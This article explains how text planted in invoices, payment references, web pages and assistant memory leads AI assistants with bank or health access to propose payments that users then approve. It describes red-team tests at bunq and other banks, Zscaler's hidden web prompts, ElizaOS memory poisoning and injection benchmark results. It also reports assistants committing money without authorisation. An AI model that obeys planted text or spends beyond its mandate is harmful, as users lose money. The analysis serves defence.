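# Planted transactions: when AI assistants with access to bank accounts and health records ask users to approve the wrong action

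## Assistants that can read and act on bank accounts and health records

A language model is a program that, given some text, produces the words likely to follow, and by itself it can do nothing else. An AI assistant is a language model connected to tools, which are ordinary programs that look up a bank balance, search a mailbox, open a web page or place an order when the model writes a request in the right format. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each offered consumers assistants that connect to medical records, bank accounts or payment cards. Most of these connections only let the assistant read data, but a few let it spend money if the user approves first.

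Much of what an assistant reads is outside text (text that neither the user nor the provider wrote), such as invoices, emails, payment references and shop pages. Whoever wrote it may want the assistant to propose a payment, or a disclosure of medical data, that the user never intended. The user then gets an approval request that looks much like the one they expected. The steps of an ordinary purchase, in which nothing goes wrong, show where an outsider could interfere.

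### From a request to a charge on the card

Suppose a user asks for the same water filter she bought in spring, for less than $40. The software around the model combines the provider's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's sentence into a single text. The model continues this text, starting with a request to search her mailbox for the old receipt. The software runs the search, adds the receipt to the end of the text and passes it all back to the model. The receipt gives a part number. The model's next request opens a shop's page, and the software adds the words on that page to the text too.

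The model also plans in text, writing intermediate notes (this part number fits, this shop charges $34, delivery takes two days) that influence what it writes next. So far, nothing has changed in the outside world.

The assistant then acts by making a tool call, a structured request with fields such as merchant, item, quantity, total and card. An ordinary program carries out whatever the fields contain, so it sends money to the wrong payee if the request names one. The program has no access to the receipt or the $40 limit unless a developer has built in a check for them.

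Before a tool call takes effect, the user usually sees a confirmation, a message or screen that asks them to allow the action. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that OpenAI launched in November, is one example. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), by the technology news site CIOL, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the merchant charges that. Even then, the order may not exist yet, because the merchant still has to confirm it, according to CIOL. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user authorised, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI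 launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

The substitute number protects against someone copying the real card details, because neither the assistant nor the shop ever holds them. It does much less for a user who approves the wrong purchase, because it pays for whatever she approved.

### Read, prepare, execute

An assistant can have three levels of access to an account. With read access, it can retrieve balances, transactions or lab results but cannot change anything. With prepare access, it can also set up an action for the user to approve, such as a full shopping cart or a draft transfer. With execute access, it can carry out the action without new approval from the user.

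Wallet launched at the prepare level because the assistant fills the cart and the user approves the payment. The Paypers reports that OpenAI expects to eventually let users approve purchases in advance, within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods they set. This would give the assistant execute access within those bounds.

An assistant's level of access depends on all its connections together, so checking them one at a time can be misleading. An assistant with read-only access to a medical record can still disclose it if it can also send email. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) addresses this case with the example of a user who wants to send a running partner a training plan based on data from Apple Health, the iPhone's store of fitness and medical data. Before ChatGPT takes an action like that in another connected app, extra safeguards check that the sharing matches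 the request, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm "some sensitive actions". OpenAI does not specify which actions those are.

### Passwords, tokens and the bank's own app

How the user grants access matters about as much as the level of access. The crudest method is sharing a password. The assistant, or a service working for it, signs in as the user and can then do whatever the user could do on that site, including transfer money. To the bank, this looks like a normal login. A senior bank official told Axios, according to a summary in Mother Jones, that banks have trouble telling one agent from another, and telling an agent with the customer's permission from one that has gone rogue. Most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves, and several large US banks moved to restrict automated access in October 2026. To withdraw a shared password, a customer has to change it, which also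 locks out every other service that relied on it.

Some products reduce this risk by having the software store the password and enter it on the login page, so the model never receives it and cannot leak it. The session that opens is still the user's own, with the user's permissions.

A revocable access token is a more precise way to grant access. It is a string of characters that stands for a particular permission, such as reading two named accounts, and the issuer can cancel it without changing the password. (It is unrelated to the payment token in a Wallet purchase.) Data-sharing services arrange this access. One is Plaid, a US company connected to more than 12,000 financial institutions. The user picks a bank, proves her identity and chooses which accounts to share. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, a Plaid representative said that the company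 shares only "permissioned financial data for specific, approved purposes", with the customer's consent. Withdrawing access is also simple, but some data can remain. According to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects, but anything that has already appeared in her conversations stays there until she deletes them.

In practice the two methods overlap. Many users give Plaid their bank login, as Mother Jones notes, while others grant access through the bank's own portal. The troubleshooting advice on the same OpenAI help page includes checking the capitalization of the username and password before trying Plaid again. When users give Plaid their login, the assistant still gets only limited access, but a company other than the bank has handled the password.

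OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health* describes a similar process for medical records, in which the user signs in to a healthcare provider's portal and syncs the records from there.

The remaining option is an assistant inside the bank's own app. The customer doesn't have to share a login outside the bank. The bank can tell which requests came from the assistant, give it fewer powers than the customer has, and show the confirmation on a screen that the assistant cannot alter. This kind of assistant is little help in comparing accounts across several banks, and it still reads text from strangers, such as payment references and uploaded invoices.

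### What the products could do in late 2026

In 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained ChatGPT agent, which carried out tasks for users, to ask permission before online purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks like banking (*OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*). Products in 2026 relaxed the restriction on banking in stages, starting with read access.

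OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, with a waitlist. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT that received records through b.well, a company that runs a network of US health data, and kept health information out of a user's other chats. By July 23, when the product had its general US launch as Health in ChatGPT, OpenAI had dropped the separation. Among people with early access, more than 70% of health-related conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, including one about choosing a restaurant. By default, ChatGPT asks before using them, but a user can turn off these prompts by choosing to always allow access.

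Those prompts concern reading data, which is all the Health connection itself does. It can compare a lab result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment or help prepare questions for a doctor. The launch announcement mentions no function for altering a record or ordering a prescription. The July change still matters for security because medical details can now appear in a conversation on any subject, alongside any other apps the user has connected.

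Anthropic followed OpenAI's January announcement within days. According to the legal news site National Law Review, subscribers to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, can connect Apple Health, Android Health Connect and the health services HealthEx and Function, and Claude can then use their lab results, health records and wearable data. Like OpenAI's, these connections only let the assistant read data.

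OpenAI released personal finance in ChatGPT on May 15, 2026, as a preview for US subscribers to the Pro plan, and later extended it to free users in the country. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. According to OpenAI, it cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, change account settings or retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes. The product will probably expand. In the May announcement, OpenAI described its plans with the phrase "from answers to action" and gave the example of a user who gets a credit card recommendation and then applies for the card inside ChatGPT, with the software company Intuit as a partner.

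The products that act are personal agents, which carry out errands with little supervision. Meta's Muse came out in September 2026 and had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. Mother Jones reports that Muse can link to bank accounts through Plaid to analyse spending. It can also buy things, and Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares its purchase approval to Wallet's check by face or fingerprint. One entrepreneur interviewed for CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* lets Muse and a rival agent search his Gmail inbox for receipts so that he can cancel subscriptions he no longer uses. Nearly all the text in an inbox like his comes from outside senders.

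OpenAI released Dots, its answer to Muse, on September 29. Each dot runs on its own computer in the cloud, with its own browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The Indian Express reports that it signs in to websites with saved passwords that the model never sees. A dot's level of access depends on whether it has a task. Without one, it does research in the background and can only read, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. At launch, Wallet worked through Dots only for US Pro subscribers, who could also link a bank account through the finance feature. One person's ChatGPT could therefore include a read-only bank connection and a card that a dot can charge.

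In December OpenAI brought Dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes, among other uses, a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is convenient, but the request is harder to check than the water filter order. The woman who wanted a filter could compare the confirmation with what she had asked for, while the television's owner asked for nothing and has only the dot's proposal to go on.

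### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

All these products rest on the same kind of model, and the model's basic operation explains why outside text is a danger to them. At each step it estimates

P(next word | all the words before it),

the probability of each possible next word given everything in the text so far. The provider's instructions are among the words before it. So are the user's request, the receipt and the shop's page. They all enter one calculation. Developers do put markers around the different parts, and they train the model to give the provider's and the user's words more authority than the words on a web page. But what training produces is a tendency. No separate mechanism stops a sentence on the page from having the effect of a command.

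Older software often keeps commands separate from data. A well-built database program sends its command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so the name cannot run as a command, whatever text it contains. Developers cannsimply copy this separation into a language model, because the model is useful for responding to the meaning of what it reads. A gas bill, for example, is an outsider's instruction to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date, and the user who hands it to her assistant wants the assistant to act on it. An assistant that ignored every instruction in outside text would be useless for paying bills.

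Prompt injection occurs when an assistant wrongly treats outside text as an instruction. (A prompt is the text that a model receives.) An attacker can cause this without breaking into an account or installing malicious software. CBS News explains that it can be enough to plant instructions in a web page, email or document that the assistant will come across during a legitimate task, and that the assistant may then ignore a limit its user set, such as a $25 cap on spending. Lynette Owens of TrendLife, an organisation that educates households about AI, told CBS News that such incidents are increasing, but gave no figures.

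The damage an injection can do depends on the assistant's level of access. An assistant that can only read, and cannot send data out, can at worst give its user a wrong answer. If it can also fill a cart, draft a transfer or address a message, the same mistake can lead it to ask the user to approve a wrong action.

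## What counts as a planted transaction

An action that an assistant proposes to its user is a planted transaction if it meets three conditions. First, an outsider set a decisive detail, such as the payee, the amount or the recipient of a medical file. Second, the user did not intend the result. Third, the action took effect because the user approved it.

In an invented example, a woman asks her assistant to pay her bills at the end of the month. One is from her builder, who repaired a wall for an agreed £480. The invoice is genuine except that someone has replaced the builder's account number with a stranger's. The assistant prepares the payment and shows her a confirmation with the builder's name and the amount. She was expecting both, so she approves, and the stranger gets the £480. She will probably find out when the builder asks for his money.

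Security writers have described similar hypothetical cases. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from the software security organisation OWASP, includes one in which planted text leads a business assistant to replace a vendor's bank details, and a trusting employee makes the transfer. *A2AS* (2025) describes hidden text in an invoice with the same effect, and adds that companies with many invoices cannot count on staff to check every one.

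### The three conditions

**An outsider set a decisive detail.** A detail, such as an account number, is decisive if changing it changes who receives what. An invoice date usually isn't decisive. The outsider doesn't have to be present when the assistant acts. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, the assistant, and an outside source that the assistant consults for the task but that has no authority to direct the assistant.

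Outsiders also often set the details of honest payments. In a test scenario from *FORK* (2026), a user asks an assistant to read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment. The genuine notice raises the rent by 100, so the payment should go from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker adds a false notice with a rent of 1,450 and a new account number. Both rents come from outside text, and the user may have known neither in advance, but she had left the amount to her landlord, not to the attacker. This fits the general rule in *On Task, Off Track* (2026) that outside text may supply information and guidance for a task, but instructions in it cannot by themselves authorise a departure from the task.

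**The user did not intend the result.** The test is whether she would still have approved the action if she had known where the detail came from and what it would do. The tenant, for example, would have approved 1,200 but refused 1,450. The user doesn't need to have had the correct detail in mind, because hardly anyone knows their builder's account number.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe many attacks as supplying a false value that, if true, would make the action appropriate. Paying the invoice would be right, for example, if the account number on it were the builder's. The false value need not look like a command. One of their examples is an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The false claim of approval may be the only thing wrong with such an email. A planted transaction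 can therefore happen without prompt injection in the strict sense, since an assistant that copies a wrong account number relies on false information without following a planted instruction.

This makes planted transactions hard to recognise from the text alone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant had authority to act, for example under a company policy, and the other made a neutral request. When they ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's prompt injection detector, on the emails, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These emails are a hard test for software trained to spot commands, but so is a false account number, which also contains no command.

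**The money would not have moved without the user's approval.** Google's Agent Payments Protocol records this approval in cryptographically protected mandates. According to *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), the mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced the mandates, so a valid transaction can still differ from what the user wanted. Whether the law would call a planted transaction "authorised" is a separate question.

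### Neighbouring problems

The builder's £480 could go astray in several other ways.

| Problem | What happens to the builder's bill | Why it is not a planted transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own mistake | The assistant misreads the invoice and proposes £840 | No outsider set the wrong amount |
| Assistant exceeding its instructions | The assistant also pays a deposit for a second job, without asking | The user did not approve the deposit |
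| Account takeover | A thief logs in with the user's password and sends himself the money | The assistant proposed nothing and the user approved nothing |
| Injected action without approval | Planted text leads the assistant to pay the stranger without a confirmation | The user approved nothing |
| Direct payment fraud | A caller posing as the builder gives the user a new account number, and she pays it | The assistant did not propose the payment |

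A mistake and a planted transaction can produce the same confirmation request, and the user can't tell which she is looking at, but they need different remedies. Mistakes are more or less random, and many are harmless or obvious, whereas an attacker chooses an error that benefits him and that the user is likely to approve. More accurate reading also helps only with mistakes, because an assistant that reads the altered invoice correctly will still copy the attacker's account number from it.

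Assistants can exceed their instructions without any attacker. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru*, a Romanian television report, relays a New York Times story about an American entrepreneur who asked an assistant to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs without his authorisation. *Trilemma* (2026) simulated assistants representing different users. Assistants built on all nine tested models showed unsanctioned behaviour, including making commitments their users had never authorised.

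In a planted transaction, the user has authorised the assistant and approves the payment, but an outsider decides where the money goes. This doesn't fit either of the two groups into which public debate tends to sort assistants. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that when banks complained about automated activity in customers' accounts, the White House adviser David Sacks distinguished assistants that users had authorised from rogue ones that could amount to cyberattacks.

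Account takeover can also involve an assistant. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* raises the case of someone who hacks a shopping account or clones a phone and then orders goods through it. The assistant may carry out the order as instructed, but the thief is posing as the user, so the real user never sees a proposal to approve.

Injected actions that run without the user's approval differ from planted transactions only in lacking that approval. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the two problems separately. One entry covers hidden prompts that made assistants leak data silently, and another covers polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. The second is somewhat broader than planted transactions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarises it as abusing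 users' trust to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information.

Advance approval falls between these two. Suppose a user allows any grocery purchase under $50, and planted text later leads the assistant to buy $45 worth of something she doesn't want. She approved the rule but never saw the purchase to confirm it, so a better-designed confirmation couldn't have helped her. It makes more sense to count this as an action without approval.

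Direct payment fraud may involve the same lie and the same loss as a planted transaction. If the woman had opened the altered invoice herself and typed the account number into her bank's app, she would have been a victim of ordinary invoice fraud. The same would be true if she had read a new account number in a fake email and dictated it to her assistant, because the false detail would have reached the assistant through her.

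### Hard cases

If someone changes a payment from £480 to £580 but the account number is correct, the extra £100 still counts as planted, although the intention condition is harder to apply because the user intended most of the payment. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) contains a similar case, in which a user asks an assistant to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false correction in the transaction data changes the total, so the assistant chooses the right tool and the right colleague but calculates the wrong amount.

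The case is harder to classify if the builder himself writes £580. If she and the builder had agreed on £480, he is an outsider who has set a detail she did not intend, and the extra £100 counts as planted. If they never discussed a price, she left it to him, so his high price does not count.

**A wanted purchase with an added subscription.** A user wants a water filter, and text on the shop's page leads the assistant to add a monthly refill plan to the cart. Her single approval covers both, which again makes the intention condition hard to apply. It seems best to treat the two items separately and call only the plan planted. Assistants are poor at separating requests in this way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that when one message contained several requests, authorisation for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases.

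Even if the confirmation listed the plan, the user may not have intended it. In discussing hidden text, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that making content available does not establish that the user will understand or reject it. The user intended the plan, at least at that moment, if she read the line, understood it and approved anyway, but not if she skimmed past it. An investigator often could not tell from the records which of these happened.

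**A shop that steers the assistant to a more expensive item.** A product description leads the assistant to propose a $39 filter instead of an equally good one at $34. The outsider condition is the hardest to apply here, because the shop wrote the description but the assistant chose the filter, and every product description is meant to influence a choice. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* reports that retailers are racing to influence what chatbots recommend. They may not need to lie to do so, since *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true.

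One workable rule is to count a purchase as planted if the steering relied on a false fact or an instruction to the assistant, and as advertising otherwise. For a travel-planning task in *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) altered the description of one of the assistant's tools so that the assistant inflated a competitor's price and recommended a preferred vendor. A user who booked on that basis would have approved a planted transaction. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, since a user misled by selectively presented facts can lose as much money as one told a small lie.

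The steering may also come from the assistant's own provider. In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, published a joint paper on AI shopping. According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), they warn that higher commissions could affect which products an assistant puts first, at the customer's expense. This is a conflict of interest rather than a planted transaction, because the provider is not an outsider in the sense used here.

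Someone may misuse data after a user has agreed to share it. For example, a user approves sharing her heart-rate data with a coaching app, which uses it for a training plan. A year later, the app's owner sells the data to an insurer. This case doesn't clearly meet the approval condition, because her approval caused the sharing but not the sale.

Helen Nissenbaum's philosophical theory of privacy, contextual integrity, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to assistants, describes a flow of information by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. The sale has a different sender, receiver and conditions, so it is a new flow that the user never approved. According to InfoCom, the banks' paper similarly proposes that any additional use or sharing of customer data should need consent.

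The answer changes if the owner planned the sale from the start and wrote the app's description to conceal it. In that case, the stated condition was already false when she approved, so the original sharing was a planted transaction. The two cases can look the same to her because she is unlikely to have evidence of the owner's plans.

### Agent-mediated deception

Li and colleagues call the wider pattern agent-mediated deception ("agent" is their word for an assistant that can act). An outsider first corrupts something the assistant relies on, such as a document, a tool or its stored memory. The assistant then passes the falsehood on to the user in a fluent answer to her request.

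Li and colleagues contrast this with phishing, in which a criminal writes to the victim directly. A phishing email arrives uninvited, so a sensible recipient wonders whether it is safe. Someone who has delegated a task is waiting for a result, so her question shifts, in their terms, from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" The woman with the builder's bill asked for the payment, so a confirmation looks to her like progress.

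The assistant with the altered invoice reports what it read and gains nothing, so the word "deception" could wrongly suggest that it is working against her. *AI Deception* (2025) surveys a different problem, defining deception as systems inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit themselves. Making the assistant more honest would not help, because an honest report would still contain the false account number.

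Security engineers have an older term for part of this, the confused deputy, which is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. OWASP applies the term to assistants that cannot tell a user's legitimate request from an injected instruction. In a planted transaction, the assistant also asks the user for permission. That should be a safeguard, but if she doesn't spot the problem, she approves the attacker's payment.

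In a planted transaction, the user's part in the deception is to approve a specific action. The nine tasks Li and colleagues designed include other kinds of agent-mediated deception, such as a hidden note in a CV that biases a hiring decision and an email that leads an assistant to silently leak private information and then delete the evidence.

Few of the 303 participants in their experiment noticed that anything was wrong. The shift from "safe" to "done" is a plausible part of the reason, but probably not all of it in a case like the builder's bill. If the woman did stop to ask whether the payment was safe, she would check the name and the amount, and both would be right. She doesn't know the builder's account number, so even if the confirmation showed the stranger's number in full, she would need another source, such as an old bank statement or a call to the builder, to see that it was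 wrong.

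## How outside text turns into a proposed payment

For the altered invoice to cost the builder's customer £480, three things had to happen. The assistant had to read the thief's text, it had to propose a payment based on that text, and she had to approve the payment. In terms of probability,

P(theft) = P(read) × P(proposed | read) × P(approved | proposed),

where the upright bar means "given that". The attack rarely works if any of the three is close to zero. Security researchers have worked mainly on the first two. They have planted text in real products, and they have counted how often models act on it in simulations.

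### What the attacker can and cannot do

A victim can lose any money the assistant can ask to spend, such as a bank balance, a card's credit limit or the funds in a cryptocurrency wallet. How much the victim gets back depends on the payment method. A cardholder can often dispute a charge, but nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

The attacker is an outsider who can write text where the assistant will read it. He can sign up for the same assistant, try out texts on his own account, and send the ones that work to thousands of people. He can't log in as the victim, change what she typed, rewrite the provider's instructions or approve a payment on her behalf, so he has to work through the assistant.

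Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe the attacker's position more formally. They write everything the model has to work with as

c = (p, d, k, h),

where p is the user's request, d is data from outside, k is fixed knowledge and h is the stored history of earlier conversations. The attacker adds some text to d or h, and he succeeds if this makes the assistant likely to take an action of his choice. With the builder's bill, the addition to d was a single account number. (Patlan and colleagues also consider attackers who write to p, but here the user writes her own request.)

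The trusted components are the user's phone or computer, the bank, the payment network and the program that carries out tool calls. They are trusted only to follow instructions correctly, so they will send money to a thief if instructed to.

The model is not on this list of trusted components because, even if its provider is honest, an outsider may have influenced anything it writes after reading outside text. That includes its explanation of why a payment is due and any confirmation in its own words. A trusted display, a screen that the assistant cannot alter, at least shows the payee and amount that the bank received. Attacks on the payment protocols that connect the trusted components are a separate problem.

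### Where an outsider can write

Health records have entry points of their own, but for payments these are the main ones:

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Payment reference | Anyone who knows the victim's account number | About a cent per transfer, and a bank account to send it from |
| Invoice | Anyone who can send the victim a document | Almost nothing for a fake; altering a genuine invoice usually takes access to someone's mailbox |
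| Email | Anyone who knows the victim's address | Almost nothing |
| Web page | Anyone with a website, or with a review or comment on someone else's | A few dollars, plus the effort of getting the assistant to find the page |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant saves for later | Usually the cost of the entry point the text came through |

### Payment references

Banking software used to only store and display payment references, so they were a poor place for an attack. But an assistant that answers questions about an account passes their text to a model.

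Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of the assistant at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They work for Blue41, the security company that ran the test. A tester sent €0.02 to an account and planted text in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved this transfer along with the others and displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

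The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention real transactions. Most advice on phishing would have been little use to the customer, since there was no strange sender or unfamiliar website to notice. The bank had filters against prompt injection, but according to Blue41, they missed this text because it looked like ordinary transaction data on its own. Blue41 sells software that monitors assistants, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that filters are not enough, but the demonstration is still good evidence that these filters failed. The bank has since fixed the problem, and Blue41 checked the fix.

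In this controlled test, the assistant showed a false message but didn't propose a payment for the customer to approve, so this wasn't a planted transaction. The test does show that P(read) can be close to 1 for any customer who asks about recent transactions, at a cost of two cents.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a more serious flaw at a different, unnamed bank. The assistant's answers could contain program code, and the customer's browser would run it inside the logged-in banking session. The researchers delivered the code in two ways, through an invoice that the customer uploads and through the references on one-cent transfers. Banks' limits on the length and characters of a reference would normally make such an attack very unlikely, but a language model can rewrite the text it reads.

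The researchers' demonstration retrieved only the account holder's email address. They argue that a real attacker could have done far more, and that only the bank's extra login checks would have stopped the attacker from emptying the account. The version with payment references was less complete than the one with the invoice, because the researchers repeated some of the planted instructions in their own request to the assistant. They did this because they were wary of sending many odd transfers through a live banking system.

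They reported the flaw on July 13, 2026. The bank replied after a reminder two days later and had a fix in place the same afternoon.

This kind of attack is closer to account takeover than to a planted transaction. It also undermines part of the threat model, because code running inside the banking session could change what the bank's own web page shows. Users could then no longer trust a confirmation on that page, though they might be able to trust one on a separate device.

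### Invoices and email

Invoices suit an attacker because they are supposed to lead to payments, so the attacker doesn't have to divert the assistant from its task. They can also contain text that the assistant reads but the user doesn't see. In Positive Security's test, blunt commands to the assistant were more likely to set off the bank's safeguards than text that gave a plausible reason for the request.

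Email is the cheapest route, and it lets an attacker choose the timing. A false builder's invoice is most convincing just after the real work is finished, and an attacker who knows the schedule can send one that day. But email providers have filtered fraudulent messages for decades, while banks have had little reason to filter payment references. An assistant that searches an inbox may also go back through years of messages, including ones the user never opened.

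### Web pages

A web page can affect only the assistants that visit it, so the attacker has to attract them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns that tried to do this. The press reported the findings in July 2026, for example in Paganini's *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (2026).

The first campaign targeted coding assistants. Its website looked like software documentation and contained search terms meant to push it up the results. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence fee as a routine step in fixing an error. The site also openly asked human programmers for the same fee, and it accepted payment by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler found nine more websites linked to the same attacker.

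The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to get models to treat the fake site as the official one. The site contained no payment request.

It is unclear whether anyone lost money. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated. Zscaler's report names no victim and gives no amount lost. Zscaler reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the fee on the website, and it suggests they may have come from earlier attacks.

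Zscaler then tested the first website on its own assistant, using 26 different models. Four of them paid: Meta's two Llama models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was involved. Zscaler had set no spending limit and had instructed the assistant to operate independently, so these were actions without approval rather than planted transactions. The results show that a website already online could get some models to pay, but Zscaler's description of them as evidence of "measurable real-world impact" is too strong for a simulation.

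The fake DeBank site misled one model when it had read other web sources but not the official site, and a different model when it had read only the fake. All 26 models got it right when they could compare the fake with the official site. This suggests that payments could also be protected fairly simply, by comparing a payee's details with a source that the attacker didn't supply.

### Stored memory

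Some assistants save notes from past conversations and read them again later. If planted text gets into those notes, it can take effect weeks later, when the invoice or web page it came from is no longer part of the conversation.

Patlan and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, studied this in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for assistants that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Assistants built with it manage more than $25 million in total. They began with an ordinary prompt injection. They connected an assistant to a wallet and an X account, then posted a reply asking it for money, and the assistant sent them a small amount of real cryptocurrency. They could stop this attack by marking replies as data and telling the model to be wary of them.

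The same precautions failed against a corrupted memory. In one test, the researchers planted a false record through the chat service Discord. When a user later asked on X for a transfer, the assistant sent the funds to the attacker's address. This was possible because ElizaOS kept one memory for all its users and platforms. An assistant with a separate memory for each user would not pass false records between users, but it could still save one from a user's own email.

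The researchers also built a simulation with more than 150 tasks and 500 attacks, and ran it with several sets of instructions. With the default instructions, attacks through memory succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the newer models tested, in 74% to 80% of cases. Another set told the assistant to show the details of every transaction and wait for the user's explicit confirmation. With those instructions, attacks through memory succeeded in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and prompt injection through outside data succeeded in at most 4%.

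The instruction to ask first helped, but the assistants completed far fewer tasks. In basic cryptocurrency tasks without any attack, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 12 of 25, compared with 21 under the default instructions. GPT-4o went from completing 68 of 78 trading tasks to 11. This was probably partly because the simulation had nobody to answer the assistant's questions. Some of the planted records also included a claim that the user had already approved the action, which gave the assistant a reason not to ask.

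d’Oleire Uquillas, in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an article on a Princeton blog, adds a detail about what happened when the assistant did ask. It requested permission as instructed, but it still offered the attacker's address as the default. A user who said yes to that question would have completed a planted transaction. It is hard to tell how common this was, because the paper's results give the overall success rate of the attacks and do not separate the cases in which the assistant asked.

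The models in this simulation date from 2024 and early 2025, and better training may reduce the problem. After Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model on examples of corrupted memory, the attack success rate on simple tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. They did not show the same result for tasks with several steps.

### How often models act on planted text

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the standard tests for prompt injection. It simulates four settings, including a bank account with 11 tools. In the bank setting, the user has 16 possible tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The attacker has nine possible goals, such as sending as much money as possible to his own account. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 cases. After each run, a program checks the account to see whether the attacker achieved his goal.

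Assistants in AgentDojo act without asking a user for approval. For an assistant that does ask, the benchmark's attack success rate is therefore a rough estimate of P(proposed | read), the chance that the assistant would propose the attacker's payment after reading the attacker's text.

This chance was high in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the most capable models, carried out the attacker's goal in 45.8% of cases across the four settings when given a simple message that wasn't tailored to it. Adding the correct names of the user and the model raised the rate only to 47.7%, so an attacker needed to know very little about the victim. Guessing the user's name wrong cut the rate to 23.2%. More capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones tended to fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

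Researchers still use the test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models from six providers on all four settings. But the best models have improved a great deal since 2024. Anthropic publishes results on prompt injection in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. When it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it included a comparison on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which gives the attacker several attempts at each scenario. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report these figures:

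| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser assistant, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If capable models now resist nearly all injections, planted transactions might soon stop being a problem.

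This objection has considerable merit. Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that its own models win, but the drop in the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts, from nearly half to 2%, is too large to explain by the choice of test. Prompt injection has become a poor way to rob one particular person who uses the best model.

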